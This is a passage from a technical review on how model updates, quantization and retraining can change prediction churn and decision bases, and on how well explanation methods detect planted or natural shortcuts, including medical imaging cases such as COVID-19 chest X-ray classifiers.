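The last column only makes sense as a share of all passages. If it were a share of the passages the old model graded correctly, GPT-5 Mini would have turned about 16% of all grades from right to wrong, too few to explain a drop of 20 to 22 points in accuracy. As a share of all passages, churn is roughly 5%, 16% and 35% for the three updates. Only the first update left accuracy roughly unchanged.

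A second prompt, which makes the model work through a list of questions about each passage, gives a better example of hidden change. With this prompt, updating from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini raised accuracy by 6.1 points on the 2019 queries and 1.0 point on the 2020 queries. But 11.5% of grades went from right to wrong, which implies a churn of about 26%.

Yu and colleagues checked for random variation by running each Gemini Flash model three times, and accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points. Individual grades could still have changed between runs. If 1% of 10,000 grades changed at random, accuracy would typically move by only 0.1 points, because most of the changes would cancel out.

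To find out why grades had changed, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the two versions' written reasoning wherever a newer Gemini Flash model had replaced a correct grade with a wrong one. With the simple prompt, the most common diagnosis (31.3%) was that the newer model had fixated on one keyword or side topic. With the list of questions, the most common diagnosis (33.3%) was that the newer model had dismissed marginally relevant passages too strictly, and in another 18.3% of cases the grade contradicted the model's own reasoning. The researchers checked 50 diagnoses by hand and agreed with them. However, the written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its grade, and the researchers had asked Gemini to find where the newer model had gone wrong.

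### Random variation between answers

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so some churn appears even when the model has not changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, ran an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B twice on 40 hard mathematics and programming problems. On 9 of them, one run was right and the other wrong, a churn of 22.5%.

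Asking each question several times helps to separate real changes from chance. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) tested two pairs of small open models on 2,000 difficult multiple-choice questions, asking each model every question ten times. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, doing reliably better on 11.0% of questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5, doing reliably better on 15.3% and reliably worse on 12.7%. The losses varied by subject, with Llama getting worse at physics and Qwen at law.

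"Reliably" is too strong a word here, because a difference of two answers in ten was enough to count. If both versions have a 50% chance of getting a question right, they will differ by at least that much about half the time by chance. But most of the changes were larger. Counting only questions that changed by at least four answers in ten still gives a churn of about 15% for Llama and 24% for Qwen. On a question with a 50% chance of a right answer, a difference that large would occur by chance only about 12% of the time.

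Cacioli also compared the Llama models' single most probable answers, as ordinary benchmark runs do. In this comparison 329 questions flipped, but 83 of them showed no reliable change over ten answers. Another 179 questions did not flip even though they were among the 425 that changed reliably, but some of those 179 may be false alarms from the low threshold.

### Flips without a new basis, and the reverse

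Even non-random churn may not mean that a model uses different features. Suppose a loan model approves applicants who score above 0.5, and compression lowers one applicant's score from 0.501 to 0.499. The decision flips, although the model still uses the same features with nearly the same weights. Dutta and colleagues found that answers with a small top margin flip most often, which suggests that much of the churn in compressed models is of this kind.

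*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studied updates of small open models and found that the old model's low confidence only partly explained which right answers became wrong. The connection was weaker on harder tasks. In one example, Qwen 2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey.

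A model can also change its decision basis without any churn. In the two-feature example, replacing model A with model B would produce no churn if both features matched the label perfectly, because the two models would give the same answers. Churn also excludes changes from one wrong answer to another. Counting those would have raised Dutta and colleagues' figures for MMLU by 43%.

### Quantized image classifiers

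Researchers have to measure reliance in both versions of a model to find out whether it has changed. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman, 2026) compared explanations of five image classifiers before and after quantizing their weights to 8 and 4 bits. The classifiers told pizza from steak in one dataset and bikes from bicycles in another.

The researchers used two explanation methods, Grad-CAM and LIME. Grad-CAM uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer to map the areas of an image that raise the score for a class. LIME makes many altered copies of an image, records the model's output for each and fits a simple linear model to those outputs. The table gives the average correlation between the original model's map and the quantized model's map for the same image.

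| Classifier | Grad-CAM, 8 bits | LIME, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.963 | 0.831 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.825 | 0.556 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.384 | 0.284 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.228 | 0.109 |

Rabbi and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as marginal and conclude that quantization can substantially change how a model reaches its decisions. But LIME, like SHAP, can give two different explanations of one unchanged model, because it alters copies of the image at random. The study did not control for this, for example by running LIME twice on each original classifier. The result for DenseNet161 suggests that LIME can be highly repeatable, but it may be less so for EfficientNet-B0. Quantization may also have damaged EfficientNet-B0 more generally. On one photograph of a bicycle, the model's confidence fell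 from 0.92 to 0.54 at 8 bits, where 0.5 would be a guess.

The researchers also tested whether each map marked areas that mattered to the model. They removed the highest-ranked areas step by step and recorded how fast the model's confidence fell, then restored them and recorded how fast it rose. The difference between the two results measures how well a map identifies the important areas. For EfficientNet-B0's LIME maps, it was 0.156 before quantization to 8 bits and 0.179 after. The two sets of maps therefore performed about equally well, although they hardly resembled each other.

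This could mean that the classifier now relied on other areas. But if several areas of a photograph are each enough to identify the object, two different maps can both do well on an unchanged model. Removing the areas on the original model's map and testing the quantized model would help to decide between these explanations.

When the original model classified an image correctly and the quantized model did not, their Grad-CAM maps tended to be opposites, with negative average correlations. Rabbi and colleagues take this as a sign that the quantized model used other parts of the image. That holds if both maps explain the same class, but if each map explains the class its own model chose, opposite maps are unsurprising, because evidence for one class, such as pizza, is evidence against another, such as steak.

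### Updated tabular models

With tabular data, researchers can change one feature at a time and so avoid LIME's random sampling. Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, replace a feature with its average in the training data and record how far the model's score for a class falls:

φ_j = f(x) − f(x with feature j at its average).

Delta-Attribution is the change in each feature's attribution between two models, calculated by subtracting the old model's value from the new one's. The tests covered 45 pairs of models, made by changing one or two settings in five types of classifier on three small datasets. The pairs were selected by setting rather than for equal accuracy, so the results show how the method behaves, but not how often models come to rely on different features while their accuracy stays flat.

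Making the trees deeper in a gradient-boosting model that classifies breast tumors caused the largest redistribution of attribution, 0.357 on a scale where 0 means that the old and new attributions are spread over the features in the same way. For a support vector machine on the same data, changing the type of curve it can draw between classes altered both attributions and outputs, and the two changes were almost perfectly correlated across patients (0.998).

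In all five control pairs, the ten most important features were the same before and after. In three of these pairs, the models differed only in how they searched for the same nearest neighbors. The controls therefore show that the method finds no change when there is none, but not how much attributions vary when a developer retrains a model with a new seed. A user would need to know that to judge whether 0.357 is large.

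Retraining on slightly different data can also change explanations. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, consider a loan applicant who learns that low income was the main reason for a refusal. The applicant raises that income, but by then the lender has retrained the model and it gives more weight to credit history. Under simplifying assumptions, the researchers prove that the weights of a retrained network move by at most

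√(L·d / γ) + C,

where d is the distance between the old and new data, L is how sharply the old model responds to its inputs, γ is the strength of weight decay and C is a small constant. Four times as much weight decay would halve the first term. In their experiments, networks with similar accuracy differed in how much their explanations changed after retraining, and weight decay and smoother activation functions made the explanations more stable.

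### Old explanations of a retrained fraud detector

Testing an old explanation on a new model shows whether the features that used to matter still do. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) ran this test on a detector of fraudulent card payments. The detector was an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and flags payments that take few splits to separate from the rest. Ozechi trained it on the earliest 354,324 payments, divided the later ones into four periods of 59,054 payments each, and for each period trained a new detector on all the data up to that point.

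An explanation ranks the 376 features by their importance to one payment's score. To test the explanations, Ozechi replaced the top five features with their median values and measured how far the new detector's score moved. Replacing the top five from the new detector's explanations moved the score by about 4%. Replacing the top five from the old detector's explanations moved it by about 3%, and replacing five random features moved it by 0.2%. Across the four periods, the old explanations had 72% to 77% of the effect of the new ones and about 14 to 16 times the effect of random features.

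The random features control well for the replacement itself, because they show that changing five arbitrary features is not enough to change the score. However, they do not control for the randomness of isolation forests. Two forests trained on the same payments with different seeds would also rank features somewhat differently, and Ozechi does not report how much of the effect would be lost between them.

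Two details suggest that this randomness could explain much of the gap. In the first period, six-sevenths of the new detector's training data came from the old detector's training data, yet the old explanations had already lost a quarter of their effect. The loss also did not grow over the next three periods, although it should have if changes in the data were the main cause.

Detection performance changed in this study too. The old detector's F1 score fell from 0.27 in the first period to 0.20 in the last, so the operator would have known from the performance figures alone that something was wrong.

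### Fine-tuning that leaves a shortcut in place

An update can also fail to change a model's decision basis when the developer wants it to. A common remedy for a shortcut is to fine-tune the model on data that do not contain it. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) tested this remedy in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, using photographs from ten classes. They added a small box to 60% of the training images, and the box's position indicated the class. They trained a ResNet-18 on these images, then fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without boxes. They also tested their own method, connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT).

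| Test images | Accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy after CBFT |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position for the right class | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box kept, photograph replaced | 83.4% | 8.8% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network could classify photographs without a box, but it still followed the box whenever there was one. The last row shows this most clearly, because there only the box indicates the label. Responding to boxes causes no extra errors on clean images, which contain none, so fine-tuning does little to remove the response. A developer who tested both networks on clean images would pick the one that still relies on the box, since it scores 1.6 points higher.

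Like Juneja and colleagues, Lubana and colleagues found that models separated by a ridge in the loss surface rely on different features. They also observed that ordinary fine-tuning usually leaves no ridge between a network's old and new weights. Their method therefore adds two terms to the loss on clean images. One pushes the new weights across a ridge from the old ones, and the other brings the network's average internal activations for each class with the box closer to those without it. Ordinary fine-tuning with a high learning rate also removed the reliance on the box, but Lubana and colleagues warn that it is likely to damage useful features from the first round of training.

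CBFT was less effective on a harder task with 100 classes. When 90% of the training images had contained the cue, the network still classified 46% of images correctly from the cue alone. The method needs images both with and without the cue, so a developer has to identify the cue before using the method.

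## Planted shortcuts: testing whether explanation methods find them

Lubana and colleagues could check whether fine-tuning had removed the box because they had put it there. Other researchers plant shortcuts to test explanation methods. Researchers usually can't tell whether an explanation of a trained network's decisions is correct, because they don't know exactly what the network relies on. But if they paste a tag onto the training images of one class, and the trained network then assigns almost any tagged image to that class, a correct explanation of those answers has to include the tag.

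It is easier to use an explanation method to confirm a suspected shortcut than to discover one nobody had thought of, because a user who suspects a shortcut can choose images that contain the relevant feature. To discover an unknown shortcut, the user has to notice something wrong in explanations of images that may not contain that feature.

### A tag, a stripe and a blurred background

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, tested both abilities on three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and telling ten dog breeds apart. In each task they planted a signal (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children before puberty.

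They then checked whether the network had learned the shortcut. They took images without the signal that the network did not assign to the marked class j, added the signal and counted how many answers changed to j:

spurious score = P(answer is j with the signal | answer was not j without it).

The researchers classed networks that scored above 0.85 as shortcut models, and those that scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals as normal. Networks between the two cut-offs fit neither group, so the results do not cover moderate reliance on a shortcut. The score is a contrastive evaluation, so the researchers judged the explanations against a behavioral probe.

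The researchers compared explanations in three ways:

- For a known shortcut, they explained a shortcut model's answer on an image with the signal and compared the result with an ideal explanation that marks only the signal. High similarity is good.
- For an unknown shortcut, they compared a shortcut model's explanations of ordinary images with a normal model's. High similarity is bad, because a user who looks at ordinary images would see nothing unusual.
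- For false alarms, they explained a normal model's answer on an image with the signal. The explanation should not resemble the shortcut model's explanation or the ideal one, because the normal model ignores the signal.

They tested four feature attribution methods that produce heatmaps. The plain gradient shows how sharply the output responds to each pixel, and SmoothGrad averages this over noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as it works back through the network. The researchers compared heatmaps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives their results for the hand X-rays.

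| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: shortcut model and ideal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: normal model and ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag: shortcut and normal model, ordinary images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Blur: shortcut model and ideal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: shortcut and normal model, ordinary images | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

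The heatmaps mark the tag when the network relies on it, but they also tend to mark it when the network ignores it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient came closer to the ideal tag-only map for normal models (0.76) than for shortcut models (0.71). A user who saw the tag highlighted could not have told which kind of network produced the map. All four methods failed on the blur, even for images that contained it, although the networks relied on it heavily.

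The figures for unknown shortcuts are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps of ordinary images would not alert a user to the tag. But similarities of 0.35 to 0.39 are weak on their own scale, so the two kinds of network produced different heatmaps. Retraining alone might explain the difference, since the tables do not give the similarity between two normal networks with different seeds. Guided backpropagation reached 0.75, but earlier research found that heatmaps from methods of this type barely depend on a network's upper layers, so they might look alike for almost any two networks.

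### Concepts and training examples

Concept activation methods measure reliance on features that the user defines. In the version that the researchers tested, TCAV, the user collects images that show a concept, such as the wrist or the hospital tag. A linear classifier then learns to separate the network's internal activations for these images from its activations for other images. The classifier's weights give a direction v, and the network's sensitivity to the concept is

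∇f_k(h) · v,

where h is the activation for an image and f_k the network's score for class k. A positive value means that more of the concept raises the score.

For TCAV, the researchers report only whether statistical tests found a difference. When they entered the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV detected the shortcut models' reliance on it and raised no false alarm for normal models. It did not detect the blur, even when they entered the blur as a concept. When they entered only six anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, the test found no difference between shortcut models and normal ones. This null result doesn't prove that the scores were the same, but it is expected, since TCAV scores only the concepts it is given. A related method, ACE, cuts images into segments and uses those as concepts, so the user doesn't have to name any. But the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25%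 of the images and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

Training-point ranking lists the training images that most affected an answer. The influence of training image i on test image t is

I(t, i) = −∇ℓ(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(i),

where the gradients show how the loss on each image changes with the network's weights, and H contains the second derivatives of the training loss. The result estimates how the loss on t would change if training gave more weight to i. Because such estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, the researchers calculated them on a linear model that imitated the network (the correlation between their outputs was 0.87).

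For a tagged test image, the top-ranked training images included more tagged ones if the network relied on the tag, so a user who already suspected this could confirm it. With ordinary test images, the test again found no difference between the two kinds of network. One common quality check was misleading because it rated the shortcut models above the normal ones. It measures how many of the top-ranked images belong to the test image's true class, and this share was higher in the shortcut models, presumably because all the tagged training images belonged to one class.

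### A study with 200 users

Adebayo and colleagues also had 200 people assess dog-breed classifiers. Thirty were machine-learning researchers, 21 were practitioners, 50 others knew the field well, and 99 had little or no familiarity with it. Participants saw either explanations from SmoothGrad, TCAV or training-point ranking, or only the model's predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Adebayo and colleagues warned only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

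| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The researchers conclude that no method worked for participants who were not warned, and that for those who were, only TCAV worked, and only for visible signals. Without a warning, though, participants who used SmoothGrad or TCAV gave shortcut models a median rating one point lower than they gave normal models, and one point lower than shortcut models received from participants who saw only predictions. The researchers mark these ratings as statistically significant, so some participants may have noticed a problem. But their median rating for shortcut models was 3, the middle of the scale, so the typical participant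 was undecided and had not found the shortcut.

Only about a quarter of the participants worked in machine learning, and none of them judged medical images. A radiologist might recognize a suspicious heatmap of a hand more easily than a layperson recognizes one of a dog. The study covers only three tools, all from 2017 or 2018. Participants also had to judge fixed explanations, whereas an engineer who suspects a tag can remove it from the image and run the model again.

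### Replacing the user with a classifier

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that the similarity measures can't distinguish a good explanation from a useless one. They tested the measures on heatmaps they had created themselves for a toy task, telling hearts from ovals. On the known-shortcut measure, perfect heatmaps scored 1.000 and pure noise scored 0.965. But Adebayo and colleagues had found an SSIM close to zero for two random images. SSIM therefore seems to depend heavily on how researchers prepare the heatmaps, so a fixed scale of "weak" and "high" similarity may not carry over between studies.

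As an alternative, Cardozo and colleagues trained a classifier to take the user's place. For each planted signal they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 normal models. The classifier learned to tell the two kinds apart from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, and the researchers then tested it on the remaining 30 of each. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In theory, the lowest loss that such a classifier can reach, in bits, is

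1 − D_JS,

where D_JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if both kinds of model produce the same explanations and 1 if their explanations never overlap. The researchers report accuracy because real classifiers rarely get close to this minimum.

The experiments used two datasets of simple shapes, one two-dimensional (dSprites) and one three-dimensional (3dshapes). The planted signals were a small square in a corner, a stripe, and noise over the whole image.

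| Dataset and signal | Integrated Gradients | Training-point ranking | Concept extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Every score is above 0.5. On 3dshapes, the classifier recognized shortcut models from heatmaps at least 98% of the time, even for images that had no signal and belonged to an unmarked class. A person would see nothing unusual in those heatmaps. On dSprites, the classifier's accuracy for such images was only 59% to 69%.

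These results are compatible with the user study, since explanations can contain a trace of the shortcut that people don't see. But the classifier learned from 140 labeled models, half of which contained the signal it later had to detect, and no auditor has that advantage. Its score therefore measures how much information an explanation carries, not how likely an auditor with a single network is to discover an unknown shortcut. A harder test would train the classifier on models with a square and test it on models with a stripe. The classifier may also be detecting a side effect of training on altered images rather than reliance on the shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues say they have no clear hypothesis for why concept explanations of unrelated images should differ at all.

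### Salience and use

The false alarms in the X-ray experiment suggest that heatmaps partly reflect the picture rather than the network. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this using 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs, some with a translucent watermark. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it helped to predict the label. In another, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it didn't help. A third version had no watermarks.

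The networks trained on the informative watermark learned to use it. Their AUROC, the probability that a network ranks a random dog above a random cat, was 0.92 on data with the informative watermark and 0.79 on data with the uninformative one. Networks trained on the uninformative watermark scored about 0.89 on all three versions of the data.

The researchers made heatmaps with five attribution methods and divided the average importance inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 1 for photographs without a watermark and about 2 for photographs with one, regardless of the network's training data. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative during training explained at most 3%. The watermark received the most importance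 in networks trained without watermarks. An edge-detection filter, which does not use the network, produced similar maps.

Clark and colleagues also reversed the files' brightness encoding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, and trained new networks on the otherwise unchanged pictures. These networks were about as accurate as the earlier ones, but three of the five methods now gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was present. One of the three, Integrated Gradients, did so only for networks that had seen watermarks in training. Another was a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backward through the network. In a well-known 2019 case, this technique seemed to show that a network recognized horses by a photographer's watermark. The network may well have done so, but the new results suggest that the heatmap would have marked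 the watermark even if the network had not used it.

Informativeness is not quite the same as reliance, however. The networks that had never seen a watermark became slightly less accurate when one appeared (their AUROC fell from 0.90 to between 0.85 and 0.87), so the watermark affected their outputs, and a heatmap that marks it is not entirely wrong. The researchers also took absolute values, which hides whether the watermark counted toward "dog" or "cat". The sign might distinguish a network that uses the watermark as evidence from one that merely compensates for it. They tested only one type of network, with the methods' default settings. Still, the networks that learned the shortcut depended on the watermark much more than the others, and their heatmaps barely showed the difference. Bilodeau and colleagues had proved that some of these methods can fail in the worst case, and the methods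 do not seem to do much better on ordinary trained networks.

If the ratios followed bell curves, the 3% would mean that the averages for the two kinds of network were about a third of a standard deviation apart. A user trying to tell the two kinds apart from the ratio in one heatmap would be right about 57% of the time. Pooling many heatmaps could make the difference clearer if the user had another network for comparison.

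### Pooling heatmaps and comparing networks

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes OSCAR, a method that does this with three networks. Suppose an auditor suspects that a network for diagnosing chest X-rays relies on the patient's sex. The auditor trains a baseline network to make the same diagnosis, using data in which sex does not predict the disease, and a third network to predict sex. OSCAR then divides each image into regions, ranks the regions by their importance in each network's heatmap, and takes each region's median rank over the test set.

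The auditor now has one ranking of regions per network. OSCAR subtracts from the audited network's ranking whatever a straight-line fit can predict from the baseline's ranking, and does the same for the sex network's ranking. The correlation between the two remainders,

ρ = corr(e_audited, e_sex),

is high if the audited network looks where the sex network looks for reasons the baseline doesn't share. This could also reduce the problem of salience, because a region that stands out in the picture should rank high for all three networks, and the subtraction would remove much of what they have in common.

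The researchers planted very strong correlations. Only 50 of the 10,000 training images of faces broke the rule that women are blond and men are not. With one standard network, ρ was 0.96 for hair color in faces, about 0.91 for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and 0.89 for Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. When the researchers raised the share of exceptions to 40%, ρ fell to around zero for the chest X-rays and below zero for the faces.

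They also tried linear probes, which did not track reliance. A probe could read a person's gender from the biased face network's activations almost perfectly (AUROC 0.982), but it did nearly as well on the baseline network (0.972), which treated the subgroups much more equally.

To use OSCAR, an auditor has to name a suspected attribute in advance, have a label for it on every image and find enough exceptions to train the baseline. The images also have to line up roughly, so that the same region shows the same part of a face or body. The auditor doesn't need to know where in the image the attribute shows. With the same labels, however, the auditor could compare accuracy across subgroups, which is how the researchers established that their networks had learned the shortcut.

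OSCAR also shows where in an image the shortcut lies. To test this, the researchers weakened the network's signals from regions that OSCAR linked to gender and strengthened those from regions linked to the task. In one face network, accuracy for the worst-off subgroup rose from 21% to 75%, while using shuffled maps instead left it at 21% on average. In chest X-rays, where signs of sex are more spread out, one network gained about four points and another lost one.

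OSCAR can miss a shortcut that appears in different places in different images, because it pools the whole dataset. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) therefore compared the three networks' heatmaps image by image and sorted the results into eight recurring patterns. They planted correlations in five datasets and trained two types of network on each. The patterns helped to find errors, since the 20% of images with the highest predicted risk contained well over 20% of the mistakes.

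Evidence that the patterns locate the shortcut itself is weaker. If they do, hiding the marked regions should narrow the accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups. Hiding the regions marked by the group maps narrowed the gap in only three of the ten combinations of dataset and network, and in one of those three, hiding random regions narrowed it almost as much (5.7 points, compared with 5.9). Hiding parts of an image can also confuse a network for unrelated reasons, so the researchers also changed the network's internal signals. Weakening shortcut regions while strengthening task regions narrowed the gap in all ten combinations, by 0.1 to 12.8 points. On the two datasets where the shortcut was the source of the image, weakening alone did not reliably help, perhaps because differences in staining or scanners affect the whole image.

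This method also requires a labeled attribute, and it handles one at a time. The "discovery" in the paper's title refers to finding the different forms that a suspected shortcut takes. Achara and colleagues suggest first using other tools to find attributes worth testing.

### Searching without a suspect

Two other methods from 2026 don't require the user to name a shortcut. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, take recordings that a classifier has labeled and silence short stretches to find which ones affect the output. They keep the most important tenth and have six audio-language models describe what remains. A text model condenses the descriptions of 30 recordings into a few concepts per class, and a concept counts only if at least three of the six models support it.

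The researchers tested this on sounds that occur together naturally. For example, they trained one classifier on applause that always came with laughter. Four of the five classifiers did significantly worse when the accompanying sound was absent, so they had learned the shortcut. For three of these, the method identified the accompanying sound: laughter for applause, male speech for cars and speaking for liquids. For the fourth, which had learned to use wind to recognize birds, it produced only "continuous sound". The fifth classifier was trained on dogs with ticking clocks but did not learn to rely on the clocks, and no clock appeared among its concepts.

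A person still has to decide which concepts are suspicious. The lists also contained odd entries, such as "explosion" for applause and "sneezing" for dogs, which the researchers attributed to the audio models misidentifying sounds.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches text data for shortcuts that nobody planted. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each as a line of code that tests whether a text has the pattern. A statistical test keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. In MNLI, for instance, the odds that two sentences contradict each other are 2.86 times as high if the word "never" appears. This association does not show that a classifier uses the word, so UNMASK has a language model rewrite examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and measures how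 the classifier's output shifts.

BERT relied on 9 of the 10 patterns and RoBERTa on 6. For classifiers of positive and negative reviews, the method confirmed no shortcuts. On MNLI, it rediscovered the shortcuts based on word overlap and negation. But researchers had been writing about these since 2018, so the language model's training data may have described them. Finding a shortcut that nobody had described would be stronger evidence. UNMASK finds candidates in the data and confirms them with a behavioral probe, without using heatmaps at any stage.

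### How planted shortcuts differ from natural ones

Planting a shortcut gives researchers control networks that they know are free of it. Without these controls, Adebayo and colleagues would have had to count a heatmap as a success whenever it marked the tag. An auditor of a real network usually has no such control. OSCAR's baseline is only an approximation of one, because a network trained on balanced data can still learn other shortcuts.

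Planted shortcuts are often stronger than natural ones. A spurious score above 0.85 means that the signal nearly always decides the answer, and a rule with 50 exceptions in 10,000 images is almost perfect. When Achara and colleagues added exceptions, their measure correctly fell as the model relied less on the shortcut, so weak shortcuts would be harder to tell from noise. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a similar experiment, in which researchers varied how often a patch appeared in the training data. They then looked for the patch in test images where they had put it, so this experiment also tested whether the method could confirm a known shortcut.

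Planted signals also tend to be compact and easy to see. Clark and colleagues warn that this can inflate the scores of attribution methods, because a method that only marks whatever stands out will mark a bright tag and appear correct. The ideal explanation is also simplified, because it attributes the decision entirely to the planted signal. A real network may combine a tag with genuine signs of disease, in which case an explanation that marks only the tag would be wrong.

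In other ways, planting shortcuts may make them look harder to find than they are in practice. Nothing about dogs would lead anyone to expect a planted stripe, but a radiologist who knows how a hospital labels its films has some idea of where to look for a real shortcut.

Naturally occurring sounds avoid some of these problems. The results of Bolaños and colleagues suggest that a stronger shortcut isn't always easier to find. Without laughter, the applause classifier's average recall (the share of each kind of recording it identified correctly) fell by about 8 points, and five of the six audio models named laughter. Without wind, the bird classifier's recall fell by 18 points, but the method produced only the vague "continuous sound", perhaps because wind is harder to describe.

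## Medical imaging cases: what exposed the shortcuts

Shortcuts in hospital data arise from the way hospitals work. We can learn about detecting shortcuts from these cases only if we know what the shortcut was, how well the model scored on in-distribution data, what exposed the shortcut, and whether anyone already knew that the model failed elsewhere. Most of the scores are AUROCs, which measure how often a model ranks a patient with the disease above one without it (0.5 is chance).

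### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

During 2020, many research groups published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such networks and examined what they had learned. Developers had usually taken X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so any systematic difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. As in the perfect-match case of the two-feature example, no in-distribution test can distinguish a sound model from an unsound one under these conditions.

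DeGrave and colleagues copied this design in their Dataset I. The X-rays of infected patients came from a GitHub repository of 408 images, mostly cropped from figures in scientific papers. The X-rays of uninfected patients came from a collection of 112,120 images from one US hospital, the NIH Clinical Center. Both groups in Dataset II came from the Valencia region of Spain, which made it look safer, but the infected patients had attended several hospitals and the uninfected patients only one, and the two collections covered different periods.

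Networks trained on Dataset I did very well on held-out images from the same dataset, but lost half their predictive performance on Dataset II. If this means half of the AUROC above 0.5, a score close to 1 would fall to about 0.75. Networks trained on Dataset II also did well on held-out images from their own dataset and poorly on Dataset I, so drawing all the patients from one region had not solved the problem.

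The researchers checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler models, including a logistic regression, had the same drop, so the network's size did not cause it. They also tested whether the drop occurred because the images from scientific papers showed more obvious disease than the Spanish ones, whose labels came from laboratory tests. The drop remained when they counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

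They then looked for the shortcuts, starting with heatmaps from Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many reference images. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that label the patient's left and right sides, arrows left over from journal figures, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Heatmaps alone are weak evidence, since the planted-shortcut experiments showed that they can highlight a hospital tag that a network ignores.

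Next, DeGrave and colleagues trained generative networks to make an uninfected patient's X-ray resemble an infected patient's, and vice versa. The networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but they often changed the side markers and image borders too. The original classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the new class, so the alterations included most of what the classifiers used. But because the networks altered lungs and markers together, the experiment could not show how much each contributed.

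Editing one feature at a time gave clearer evidence. The researchers swapped the side markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-ray. This lowered the network's odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about 280 for the infected patient and raised them by a factor of about a million for the uninfected one (changes in log odds of −5.63 and +13.85). As a control, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these lowered the infected patient's odds as much as the marker did, and only four raised the uninfected patient's odds more. In another X-ray, moving the shoulders to the top of the image, where they usually appeared in infected patients, multiplied the odds by about 700. These figures come from individual images, so they don't measure how often a marker determines the network's answer.

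The researchers set out to find the shortcuts after they saw performance drop on new data, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that a system may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that the problems become clear only over many images.

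### When the new hospital has the same shortcut

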